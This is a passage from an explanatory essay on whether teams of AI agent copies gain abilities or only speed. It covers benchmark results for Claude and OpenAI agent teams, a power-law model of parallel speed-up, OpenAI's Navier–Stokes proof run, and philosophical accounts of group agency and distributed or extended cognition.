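A comparison at one time limit can't show whether a team can do things a single agent can't or only does the same things sooner. Experimenters have to let the single agent run until its score stops rising, which is expensive on the long tasks where teams are most attractive. They also have to give it a way to keep working once its context window is full, since a full window could itself stop the score from rising.

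### Anthropic's tests of Claude teams

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 compares a single agent with three kinds of team, all at max effort:

- A lead agent that can only start workers and must wait until all of them have reported.
- A fixed team of three or five agents that all see the whole task, have the same tools and can message one another. One of them coordinates and submits the answer.
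- A lead agent that keeps working while up to four workers run. Each worker sees only the lead's instructions, but can message the others.

On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the main results were:

| Configuration | Token limit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10 million | 84.3% |
| Fixed team of five | 1 million per agent | 85.4% |
| Lead that waits for its workers | None for the lead | 88.5% |

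The fixed team took 20% as long as the single agent. Anthropic calculates these times from token counts at fixed processing speeds, plus measured tool time, so that busy servers don't distort the comparison. The team's 1.1-point lead is about 14 of the 1,266 problems and could be chance, so the result is good evidence that the team is faster but weak evidence of any other advantage.

The lead that waited for its workers solved about 53 more problems than the single agent, a gain of 4.2 points that is unlikely to be due to chance. But its total budget had no limit, and Anthropic found that a single agent's score also generally rises with more tokens, so part or all of the gain could come from the extra budget.

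The speed-up was greatest on hard problems. Anthropic rated each problem's difficulty by how often earlier Claude models had solved it. The team of five was no faster on problems those models had always solved, probably because coordination took up the time the team saved. On problems the models had solved less than half the time, the median speed-up was about threefold.

Anthropic also ran teams on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program without seeing its code, and scored the work after every 100,000 tokens to get a curve for each configuration. On 166 tasks, a team of three reached a score of 0.6 about 1.8 times sooner than a single agent and stayed ahead for most of the run. The curves then flattened and converged near the end, as expected if the team was only faster. In both tests, the teams saved time but used more tokens than the single agent.

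Four months later, Anthropic tested larger groups with Claude Opus 5.5. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the model's system card compares 1, 10, 30 and 100 agents. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. So adding agents beyond ten mostly made the work faster. The biggest improvement came from going from one agent to ten, but it is harder to interpret, because the fact that groups of 10 and 30 caught up doesn't show whether a single agent would have.

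An operator can also raise a single agent's effort setting instead of giving it more time or adding agents. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on Vibe Code Bench, a coding test, using GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium and max effort. The teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much. The difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons, for Sol at medium effort. This is not very strong evidence, since at the usual 5% threshold four comparisons would produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time. Vals AI concludes that a team can raise the score, but that operators should also consider a single agent at higher effort.

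### How much faster is a larger group?

Economists have a simple model of what happens when more people work on the same problem. If N workers each produce one unit a day when working alone, together they produce

N^λ

units a day, where λ (lambda) measures how well the work can be done in parallel. If λ = 1, twice as many workers produce twice as much. If λ = 0, extra workers add nothing. Values in between mean that workers duplicate one another's efforts or get in one another's way, and economists therefore call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* makes the same point about AI agents, which need to coordinate to avoid this.

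If λ = 0.6, a group of 100 agents produces 100^0.6 ≈ 16 times as much per day as one agent. It finishes a fixed amount of work about 16 times faster but uses 100 times as much labour per day, so the work takes about 6.3 times as much labour in total (100/16).

| λ | Speed-up with 100 agents | Total labour, relative to one agent | Speed-up with 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
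| 0.6 | 16 | 6.3 | 250 |
| 0.7 | 25 | 4 | 630 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 10,000 |

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimated in 2026 that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents. Understanding AI quotes him as saying this is very much in line with economists' estimates for human teams.

The Opus 4.8 results give similar values of λ. A threefold speed-up with five agents implies λ = ln 3 / ln 5 ≈ 0.68, and a 1.8-fold speed-up with three agents implies λ = ln 1.8 / ln 3 ≈ 0.54. The fivefold reduction in average time on BrowseComp would imply λ = 1, but different token limits confound that comparison. The single agent could spend up to ten million tokens one after another on a problem it never solved, while each team member had to stop after one million.

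These estimates come from particular models, tasks and ways of organising a team, so λ isn't fixed. According to Understanding AI, it might rise as companies train models to cooperate. It could also be higher for research where agents can check their progress as they go, since Park and colleagues found that teams helped most on that kind of work.

### The case for steeper diminishing returns

Naam argues that the gains from larger groups on hard problems shrink even faster than these figures suggest. He distinguishes several kinds of diminishing returns. Under a power law, doubling the output takes four times the input if the exponent is 0.5, and 1,024 times if it is 0.1. Under a logarithmic law, each tenfold increase in the number of agents adds the same number of points to a score. Under a sub-logarithmic law, the second tenfold increase adds fewer points than the first, and the score may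 stop rising. Naam thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams points to logarithmic or sub-logarithmic gains.

Naam contrasts this with the assumptions in forecasts of rapid AI progress. One model, by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers (λ = 1). Another, by Alan Chan and colleagues, assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast (an exponent of about 1.4). Naam says experiments with real groups of agents show far smaller gains.

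Scores can grow logarithmically with the number of agents even when speed follows Ord's power law, because the task itself can give logarithmic returns to time. Suppose a single agent gains five points each time it works twice as long, and that λ = 0.6. Doubling the number of agents is then worth 0.6 of a doubling in time, or three points. Going from one agent to 100 is 6.6 doublings, so the group would score about 20 points more than one agent in the same time. A curve that flattens as the group grows doesn't by itself show that the agents are cooperating badly.

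Benchmark scores also can't go above 100%. Once a group has solved every test problem within its reach, adding members can't raise its score, even if they would help a great deal on problems the test leaves out. So some of the saturation in the data may come from the tests.

Naam also cites OpenAI's experience with its own staff. Token use per researcher rose 124-fold, but each researcher ran only about 60% more experiments. If tokens were the only input that mattered, this would imply an exponent of about 0.1. But experiments need computing power as well as planning, and a shortage of computing power could limit how many are run, however many agents are available.

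Naam acknowledges that the experiments are imperfect and that he has less data than he would like, and he expects to revise his estimates. His charts also extrapolate from about 100 agents, where there are measurements, to a billion, ten million times as many.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI provided the most famous example of a large group of AI instances in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Since the 1930s, mathematicians have wondered whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit within a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000.

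OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a singularity can form in a fluid that starts at rest, when a smooth external force acts on it. This settles the official problem, because two of its four versions ask for such a counterexample. The run that found the proof had these dimensions:

| | Navier–Stokes | All problems in the same effort |
|---|---|---|
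| Agents working at once | About 10,000 in the successful group | Not given |
| Time from launch to proof | About 88 hours | |
| Messages between agents | 2.7 million | 4.9 million |
| Output tokens | About 130 billion | About 300 billion |

The agents wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, so they mostly worked without communicating. OpenAI executives told reporters the cost was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price for GPT-6 Astra, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million. OpenAI used a stronger, unreleased model whose running costs it has not published.

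#### What people did during the run

The agents worked for 88 hours with human direction. OpenAI's staff chose the problems and split the agents into groups whose members could communicate only with each other. The staff asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that flows can break down, so no group had to decide which answer to pursue.

OpenAI also gave the agents easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution as a starting point. If the Euler group started with the others, the main effort on Navier–Stokes lasted less than 40 hours, so the 88 hours may overstate how long all 10,000 agents worked on it.

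Later, the staff had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, collect the most useful ideas from each group, then passed them to other groups in new prompts. The successful group received such guidance. OpenAI also replaced the model with a further-trained version while the agents were working. The number of agents, the model weights and the instructions all changed during the run, so no one can tell from the final result how much each change mattered.

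#### Where the proof stands

After the agents had found the proof, GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, and the checker accepted it. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the official problem, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. TechSpot noted that outside mathematicians had not yet reviewed the paper when OpenAI announced it. But Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta he was thrilled that it had been solved.

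The proof also owes a lot to earlier work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had shown how to combine infinitely many smooth flows into one with a singularity, but the force needed to drive it was not smooth. OpenAI's agents had to make the force smooth, which is a narrower task than finding a strategy from scratch.

Credit for the proof is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on closely related problems with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, alleges that OpenAI heard of their progress and adopted their method. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denies the rumours about the proof's origins. OpenAI says it did not see the pair's work but can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products improved its models.

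### How much credit does the group deserve?

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on cooperation between agents, gives most of the credit to the model. Understanding AI quotes him as saying, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent". He also said he had no evidence that the problem required 10,000 agents. He said 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tried because running thousands of agents is so expensive.

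Brown knows the system far better than outsiders do, but he estimated the 10% rather than measuring it. Checking it would take at least two more runs, one with the same model and far fewer agents, and one with 10,000 agents on an older model such as GPT-6 Astra. If both runs failed, the proof would have needed both the new model and the large group, and giving either a percentage of the credit would make little sense.

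The λ model gives a rough prediction for the smaller run. With λ = 0.6, a tenth of the agents would work at a quarter of the speed, so 1,000 agents would need about two weeks instead of 88 hours, at around 40% of the cost. A single agent would need 250 times as long as the full group, or about two and a half years. With Ord's range of 0.5 to 0.7 for λ, the single agent's time would be anywhere from one year to a little over six.

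These figures extrapolate an estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol to a much stronger model and probably to far larger groups. They also depend on a single agent being able to solve the problem at all. Nobody is likely to test that, because an operator who started such a long single-agent run would probably replace the model with a better one long before it finished, as OpenAI did within 88 hours. For a problem this hard, the claim that a group only brings the result sooner is therefore almost impossible to check by experiment.

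### When speed becomes an ability

Faster work can sometimes lead to new abilities. If a group of agents speeds up a company's AI research, the agents don't become more capable, but the company can train a better model sooner. Brown doesn't expect large groups to speed up AI research a hundredfold any time soon, though he doesn't rule out a threefold gain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the company's internal measures don't show that AI has caused a sustained doubling of its pace of development.

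Waiting for experiments limits how much extra agents can speed up research. Suppose a project takes a single agent 100 hours, and 30 of them are spent waiting for training runs that can't go any faster. A group of 100 agents with λ = 0.6 would cut the other 70 hours to about 4.4, so the project would take about 34 hours, a 2.9-fold speed-up rather than 16-fold. Even an unlimited number of agents would need at least 30 hours.

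Many tasks also come with a deadline. A forecast of tomorrow's storm is useless if it arrives next week, and a repair to a security hole has to be ready before attackers use the hole. Whether a system can do such a task depends on how long it takes. If a single agent needs T hours and the deadline is D hours, a group that follows the λ model needs at least

N = (T / D)^(1/λ)

agents to finish in time. Suppose one agent could solve a day's three Olympiad problems, but only in 40 hours. The contest allows 4.5 hours, so the agent would fail every time. With λ = 0.6, a group of 39 copies would finish within the limit, although no copy knows any mathematics that the single agent lacks. An evaluator who asks whether the system can produce the proofs would find no difference between the agent and the group. One who asks whether it can produce them within the contest's time limit would find that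 only the group can, and that it gained this ability through speed alone.

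## Can a group of copies be an agent in its own right?

People often talk about organised groups as if they were individuals. They say that a company wants to enter a market, or that a court believes a defendant broke a contract. Philosophers disagree about whether such sentences are literally true. If they are, and if similar sentences about a team of AI copies are too, then "the team solved it" could mean more than "its members solved it between them".

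Philosophers use the word "agent" differently from AI developers, and Christian List and Philip Pettit give a widely used definition in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. For them an agent is anything that meets three conditions:

- It has representational states, which encode how things are.
- It has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be.
- It can process these states and act on them, so that it intervenes when the world doesn't match its goals.

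Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it meets all three conditions. The conditions don't mention consciousness. List and Pettit's standard example is a simple robot, and *Beyond Personhood* (2024) points out that many AI systems seem to qualify. An instance that reads a failing software test, has instructions to make it pass, and edits the code plausibly meets all three. It is harder to say whether several instances also meet them as a group.

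### When does a group count as an agent?

List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that some groups really are agents. Economists treat firms as profit-maximisers, and political scientists model states as rational players, because they can't otherwise make sense of what firms and states do. If we can't explain something's behaviour well without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property. Physicists accept that electromagnetic fields exist for the same kind of reason.

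The argument covers only groups that we can't explain well without treating them as agents. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment don't qualify. In List's view, striking workers don't qualify either. They cooperate and may share intentions, but each worker remains the one who acts.

List compares group agents with AI systems and suggests that a firm is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on "social" hardware, while a robot runs on electronic hardware. A team of copies is organised like a firm but runs on electronic hardware. He also says that researchers on multi-agent systems mostly study how agents interact, and less often ask whether the whole system is an agent.

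### Three judges and two verdicts

List and Pettit showed in 2002 that we can't always treat a group as believing whatever most of its members believe. Their paper describes a puzzle called the discursive dilemma.

Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
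|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority's are not. The defendant is liable if the court votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, but not if it votes directly on the conclusion. The judges hold the same opinions in both cases, so the verdict depends on the voting procedure as well as on their opinions.

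A court that votes on each premise separately can reach a verdict that every judge rejects. Suppose liability requires three conditions, and each of three judges thinks a different one fails. Every condition then passes by two votes to one, so the court finds the defendant liable although all three judges disagree. List uses results like this to argue that members' views can together determine the group's view on a question even when their views on that question alone do not.

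The problem also arises with numerical estimates. In an example from Dietrich and List's *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026), three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the first two. The median estimates are 106,000 euros and 26 million workers, which implies a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, but the median estimate of GDP is 2,900 billion. The average estimates are also inconsistent.

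Dietrich and List prove that this can't be fixed with a cleverer rule. When three or more questions constrain one another, as in these examples, no rule can do all of the following:

1. Accept any combination of consistent individual views.
2. Always produce a consistent group view.
3. Treat all members equally.
4. Treat two competing views equally when the group divides between them.
5. Decide each question only from the members' views on that question.
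6. Keep its result when another member comes to agree with it.

Voting on premises gives up the fifth property, because the court's verdict on liability depends on what the judges think about the contract. This gives judges a reason to vote dishonestly. If Judge 2 falsely votes that there was no valid contract, the court rejects that premise and reaches the verdict Judge 2 wanted. Dietrich and List show that a rule with the first property can rule out such manipulation only if it also has the fifth and sixth.

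The procedure also affects how often a group is right, which matters to operators who combine several copies' answers. Suppose both premises are true, and each of eleven copies judges each premise correctly 70% of the time, independently. A copy gets both right only 49% of the time, so a direct vote on liability is correct 47% of the time. A vote on a single premise is correct 92% of the time, and the votes on both premises are correct 85% of the time. With 101 copies, the direct vote is correct only 42% of the time, while voting on the premises is almost always right. If one premise were false, eleven copies would reach the right verdict slightly more often by voting directly (99%) than by voting on the premises (93%).

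Dietrich and List also prove a multi-question version of Condorcet's theorem. If members are independent and competent enough, the median rule tends towards the truth on every question as the group grows, so its inconsistencies disappear. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which violates the independence condition, so an operator can't count on removing the inconsistencies by adding copies.

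### Three ways to organise copies

In the simplest arrangement, the copies answer independently and software counts their votes. Each copy may represent the question and aim to answer it, but the software holds only the count. It doesn't carry a belief from one question to the next or pursue a goal. If three separate votes gave the answers in the bottom row of the judges' table, nothing in the arrangement would detect the contradiction. The group therefore doesn't meet List and Pettit's conditions.

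MAKER, the system that solved the Towers of Hanoi with a million small votes, comes closer to being an agent because each vote produced a position from which the next instances continued toward a fixed goal. But each step took its position from the previous answer, so the system could not have detected it if someone had moved a disk on a real board.

A team made up of a lead agent and workers meets the conditions more easily, but mostly because the lead meets them by itself. An observer can explain what Samway and colleagues' planning teams did from the lead's goals and what it had read, treating the workers much like search tools. Calling the whole team an agent adds little to this explanation.

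Treating the group as an agent would add more if the lead instance were replaceable. Suppose a scaffold keeps the plan and findings in files and starts a fresh lead whenever the old one's context window fills up. No instance then holds the goal and the findings from start to finish. To explain why the work keeps the same direction, an observer has to refer to the files and the rule for replacing leads, just as they would refer to a firm's records and bylaws to explain why its strategy survived a change of chief executive.

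Peers with a shared record seem the best candidates of the three. In Park and colleagues' teams, every member had the same goal and acted on a log of results that no member had obtained alone. But the team never adopted a view as a team. Each member decided for itself which approach to follow, and no procedure reconciled conflicting entries in the log. These teams look more like striking workers than like a court, though they would be closer to a court if they voted on which findings to accept and members had to act on the outcome.

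Conventions can also develop among peers without a designer. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) discusses AI agents on a shared message board who recognised offices and issued instructions in the name of a collective interest. But it notes that philosophical accounts of group agency generally require much more than coordination. An agent called PHASEONE[big] was a major coordinator there, but not the project's sole author. Observers looking for a leader to blame may therefore pick the most visible member even if most of the direction came from elsewhere.

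On List's account, when a group is an agent, its actions don't automatically count as its members' actions. People can still be responsible for them if they knowingly carried them out, authorised them or designed the organisation. For a team of copies, the last two roles would fall to the company that runs it and the engineers who wrote the orchestration. List also sets a higher standard for moral agency than for intentional agency, so a team could meet the three conditions for intentional agency without being a moral agent.

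### A test based on behaviour

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) defines collective agency by behaviour, because it is hard to look inside a group for beliefs and goals. Under this definition, a group is a collective agent if treating its joint actions as the rational choices of one agent with one goal predicts what the group does, including when circumstances change.

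They illustrated this with a simulation of 1,000 citizens in five countries. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizen i benefits from the country's own pollution q up to a point and suffers from the world total Q, with a utility of

a_i · q − b_i · q² − d_i · Q²

where a_i, b_i and d_i differ from person to person. Jørgensen and colleagues changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and recorded the new pollution levels. They then fitted a simpler model with five agents, one per country, each with a utility function of the same form. Finally, they tested its predictions on 500 new changes, against a baseline which assumed that pollution stayed the same.

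| How each country votes | Prediction error, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty worthwhile, and the country picks the best total outcome | 95.0% lower |
| The country picks the median preference | 88.6% lower |
| One citizen, chosen at random, decides | 9.3% higher |

The same citizens therefore behave much like a single agent under the first two rules but not under the third. The first result holds by construction, since adding up the citizens' utilities gives a function of the same form. The failure under the third rule is partly due to chance, because no model can predict which citizen the lottery will pick. The simulation demonstrates the method and doesn't closely resemble real countries.

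Almost anything can be described as an agent if the observer can choose its goal freely. A stone, for example, behaves exactly like an agent that is indifferent to everything. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore count a group as a non-trivial agent only if its behaviour changes when its situation changes. They prove that, under a technical condition, a group can't be a non-trivial agent if no member's way of acting depends on what the rest of the system does. This condition on members appears to hold for separate copies that answer a question the same way whatever happens to their answers.

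Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying the framework to teams of language models but have not yet done so. An experimenter could take a team that writes fast programs, start rewarding short programs, and check whether the whole division of labour shifts as it would if a single optimiser had arranged it. Such tests could also help with safety methods that have AI systems debate each other, because those methods fail if the debaters act as one agent.

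### Accounts that need no group agent

The philosopher Michael Bratman explains acting together in terms of individuals' plans. Suppose two people paint a house together. Each intends that they paint it, and each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention. Their detailed plans fit together, so they don't try to paint the same wall in two colours. All of this is common knowledge between them. Bratman holds that such interlocking plans are enough for a shared intention, without requiring a further agent to have it.

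Copies that share weights often make similar plans, but those plans don't necessarily interlock. The eleven runs on Naskręcki's problem started out alike, but they were like people who separately decide to paint the same house. Instances' plans can interlock only if each instance's context contains some information about what the others are doing.

The peer instances in Park and colleagues' work come close to meeting Bratman's conditions, provided that instances can have intentions at all. Each one fits its approach around the others'. Sharing weights can make this harder, because copies with similar contexts tend to choose the same approach, and the team then needs a rule for which copy changes its approach. A worker that sees only its own subtask can't intend that the team complete a larger task it doesn't know about.

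Bratman's account can complement List and Pettit's. Deborah Tollefsen, in *Groups as Agents*, suggests that shared intentions may be how organisations form and maintain their agency over time. List also accepts that joint action can help bring about a group agent, though it isn't enough on its own.

Kirk Ludwig rejects group agents altogether. On his analysis, "the neighbours lifted the car" means that there was an event of lifting the car and that each neighbour was an agent of it. The sentence can therefore be true without a group agent, even though it seems to refer to one. In the same way, "the team solved the packing problem" would mean that each instance contributed to solving it.

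Ludwig's analysis requires a way of counting individuals, which is easy for neighbours but not for copies. If every instance is an individual, a team of five instances has five agents. But one could also treat the weights as the individual and the instances as five things it is doing at once, in which case there is one agent and no group. Instances with different contexts can reach opposite conclusions, however, and the three judges in the table could be copies of one model that had read different files. This favours counting instances, at least while their contexts differ.

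Critics of group agency also object that the three individual votes and the rule completely explain the court's verdict. The objection applies even more clearly to AI teams, whose operators can keep every message and all the orchestration code. In practice, though, nobody could follow the millions of messages behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Whether a group of that size is an agent may therefore depend on whether "indispensable" means impossible to do without in principle or only in practice.

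### Abilities without an agent

A group may be able to do something without being an agent. Five strangers on a beach may be able to drag a boat out of the water even if they have never spoken and nobody would say they had beliefs as a group. Collins argues in *Abilities and Obligations* that groups like this have abilities, but that large groups that are not agents, such as humanity or carbon emitters, can't have obligations.

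Philosophers who accept joint abilities disagree about who has them. Albertzart (2025) writes in *Joint abilities* that the dominant view attributes them to the members together, as a plurality, but she defends a relational account. Miller, in *Joint Abilities, Joint Know-how and Collective Knowledge*, attributes them to the individuals, who possess them jointly, and ties them to joint action.

These views differ on best-of-n. Fifty separate copies with a perfect verifier would very probably solve Naskręcki's problem. But the copies have no joint ability in Miller's sense, because one success is enough and the failed runs contribute nothing to it. On the plural view, one could say that the fifty copies can solve the problem, meaning only that some of them probably will. Wang and colleagues' teams, whose members built on one another's work to write faster graphics programs, fit Miller's description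 much better.

A related debate is whether a group can know how to do something that none of its members knows how to do. Habgood-Coote, in *Collective Practical Knowledge Is a Fragmented Interrogative Capacity*, thinks any good theory has to allow for this. *Group Know-How* argues that the skill of a sports team or two tango dancers does not always reduce to what the individuals know how to do. The same may hold for knowing facts. In an example from LSE's *Who Knows?*, a physicist develops an interpretation of a theory, and a mathematician proves that parallel universes exist if the interpretation is correct. They never communicate. An assistant who understands neither part adds both results to a prepared draft and publishes it. The article concludes that the team knows that parallel universes exist, although nobody on it does.

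An orchestration program that pastes the workers' reports together plays the assistant's role. If a lead agent reads both reports and draws the conclusion, the lead has that knowledge, so it is no longer something only the group knows. Whether a team knows something that none of its members knows can therefore depend on whether the design ever brings the pieces together in one context window.

Copies are also more interchangeable than the physicist and the mathematician, whose team would fail if a second physicist replaced the mathematician. Two copies have the same training, so either could do the other's part after reading the other's files. When a copy cannot do a task alone, it usually lacks information or time, and an operator can supply both. The clearest exception is skill at working with others, such as dividing up a search or deciding when to abandon one's own approach, which an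 instance cannot use when it works alone.

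## Does distributed or extended cognition make the whole system the thinker?

If a team can know something that none of its members knows, it may also do thinking that none of its members does. Two theories from the 1990s lend this idea some support. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) treated a ship's navigation crew and its instruments as one system that computes. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argued that one person's mind can include things outside the body, such as a notebook. People often treat the two theories as one, but they differ on who does the thinking in a team of copies.

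### How a crew finds its ship's position

Hutchins, an anthropologist and civilian researcher for the US Navy, went to sea in 1984 to study how individuals think outside the laboratory. After his first stay on a ship's bridge, he realised how much of the thinking the crew did together.

Near land, the crew had to plot the ship's position on a chart every few minutes. This took about five people, and one round went roughly like this:

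1. The plotter chooses landmarks that appear on the chart, such as a lighthouse and a water tower.
2. Sailors on either side of the ship find the landmarks through a telescopic sight and read off their compass directions, called bearings.
3. They report the bearings by telephone to a recorder, who writes them in a log.
4. The plotter sets each bearing on a kind of protractor and draws a line through the landmark on the chart. The ship is where the lines cross.

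If the lighthouse is due east of the ship and the tower is due north, only one point on the chart fits both bearings. Either bearing alone leaves a line of possible positions.

Hutchins calls this a computation, meaning that representations pass from one medium to another. A direction seen through the sight becomes a spoken number, then an entry in the log, then an angle on the protractor, and finally a pencil line. The same description covers steps inside and outside people's heads, so he doesn't need a theory of what happens inside each head. He treats the team as the unit that computes because the team and its instruments carry out the whole process together, and no member does it from start to finish.

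Hutchins also uses the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry it out. He finds that all known ways of navigating solve the same problem, though Western and Micronesian navigators use different procedures and equipment. A single agent and a team working on the same task can differ in the same way.

Hutchins argues that a group's cognitive properties depend on how it is organised, so an observer can't predict them from the members' properties alone. He doesn't assume that groups do better, and his simulation of communities of small neural networks led him to conclude that more communication doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues found something similar when the members of very large AI teams copied one another.

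His description fits Park and colleagues' teams well, since a result passes from one instance's context window to the shared log and then into another instance's window. It also fits a payroll office, where working hours pass from timesheets to a ledger to payslips. The description explains how a system gets its result, but showing that the system thinks takes a further argument.

### Otto's notebook

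Clark and Chalmers begin with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape in the mind takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it on screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant did the same job, we would call it part of the player's thinking, so Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

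"The Extended Mind" proposes a general rule, the parity principle. Under this rule, something in the world is part of the thinking if we would readily count what it does as thinking had it happened in the head.

Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, and that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook. If his notebook had said 51st Street, he would have had a different belief, even with the same brain.

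They list four features that make the notebook part of Otto's mind:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically accepts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted the information in the past, and that is why it is there. (They are unsure whether this one is necessary.)

Another person can also play the role of Otto's notebook, such as a partner someone relies on completely. The shared log in Park and colleagues' experiments fits less well, because agents were supposed to check a teammate's result rather than accept it automatically. An agent's own notes would be a better match.

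### One larger mind or a system without a centre

Otto is still the one who believes, and the notebook only adds to a mind that already exists. The navigation crew has no such central mind, and Hutchins doesn't treat the other sailors as extensions of the plotter's mind. In *Collaboration, Exploitation, and Distributed Animal Cognition*, Theiner marks this difference by calling extended cognition "exploitative" and distributed cognition "collaborative".

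Suppose a lead agent sends out workers, accepts their reports and writes the answer. On the extended view, the workers may be part of the lead's thinking, and the ability to solve the task belongs to the lead. On the distributed view, the team is the unit of cognition, and the lead is one part of it. If a team of five has no leader but shares a log, on the extended view there could be five overlapping minds, each including that log, while on the distributed view there is one system.

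### Is everything connected to a thinker part of the thinker?

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa mock the extended view with a riddle: Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse Clark of inferring that a tool is part of a thinker's mind from its close interaction with the thinker. But a nerve is coupled to the muscle it controls without being part of that muscle.

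Adams and Aizawa argue that we need to know what makes a process cognitive before we can decide where thinking stops. They propose that a cognitive process must involve content that doesn't depend on convention. The printed word "dog" means a dog because English speakers use it that way, but a thought about a dog doesn't get its meaning from an agreement. The writing in Otto's notebook has only conventional meaning, so by this test it isn't part of his thinking. They claim that thinking in fact happens only inside the head, but accept that it could happen outside it in principle. They also admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what counts as cognitive.

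Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* with a riddle of his own, about a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex. The neuron can't see a pattern by itself, but it is part of a system that can. By the same reasoning, a pencil could be part of a thinking process even though it can't think. Clark also pointed out that people can reason with mental pictures of overlapping circles, whose meaning in set theory is conventional. Adams and Aizawa answered that the convention explains what the circles mean on paper, but the mental picture could get its meaning in another way.

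The riddle about the pencil is less of a problem for a team of copies, because the copies are all the same kind of thing, so if one thinks, the others do too. If the text a language model writes has only conventional meaning, Adams and Aizawa's condition might exclude every instance as well as the log between them. But their warning about coupling still applies. Two people talking on the telephone both think, but the connection doesn't make them a single thinker.

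### Thinking that only depends on its surroundings

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, prefers a more cautious explanation, which he calls embedded cognition. On this view, people rely heavily on tools and the layout of their surroundings, often in unexpected ways, but the thinking itself stays inside the person. Similarly, historians can't fully understand the German invasion of Poland without knowing about Germany's economy in the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

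Rupert also finds a dilemma in the four features of Otto's notebook. If only the first three matter, then anyone who can ring directory assistance already believes the correct number of every person listed, which is absurd. Requiring the fourth feature, past conscious acceptance, removes the absurd beliefs. But conscious acceptance happens inside the person, so internal processes have a special status, and it is simpler to call the notebook a tool.

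He then compares memory kept in a notebook with memory in the brain. Someone who tracked a conversation by writing it down and flipping through the pages would ruin the conversation, whereas ordinary memory copes easily. He concludes that a science of memory gains little by putting notebooks and brains in one category. Clark and Chalmers had already argued that differences in speed and ease of access are shallow, because something counts as a belief by the role it plays in guiding action.

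These differences are smaller for a language model. An instance reads its own earlier reasoning as tokens in its context window, and it reads a teammate's log entry the same way once it opens the file. Still, Rupert's cautious explanation predicts everything that Park and colleagues observed. Each instance does better when it can read what the others have found, whether or not we call the log part of its mind.

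Rupert deliberately leaves groups such as the navigation crew out of his argument. He accepts that a group might have mental states, but thinks we understand individual minds much better and should start there.

### Theiner, Allen and Goldstone on group cognition

Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010), in *Recognizing group cognition*, ask whether groups have particular abilities that we ascribe to individuals, such as solving problems and remembering, without trying to define thinking in general. One of their examples is the guessing game that Riedl later gave to language models. In human groups, some players came to react strongly to feedback while others hardly changed their numbers, and this division of roles improved the group's results. In another example, a group assembles a radio although no member remembers all the steps.

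They argue that such abilities depend on how the group is organised and are more than the members' abilities added together. To make "more than added together" precise, they use William Wimsatt's account of aggregates. A property of a whole is merely aggregate if it meets four conditions:

- Swap: it stays the same when we exchange parts or replace them with equivalent ones.
- Resize: it changes only in amount, and not in kind, when we add or remove parts.
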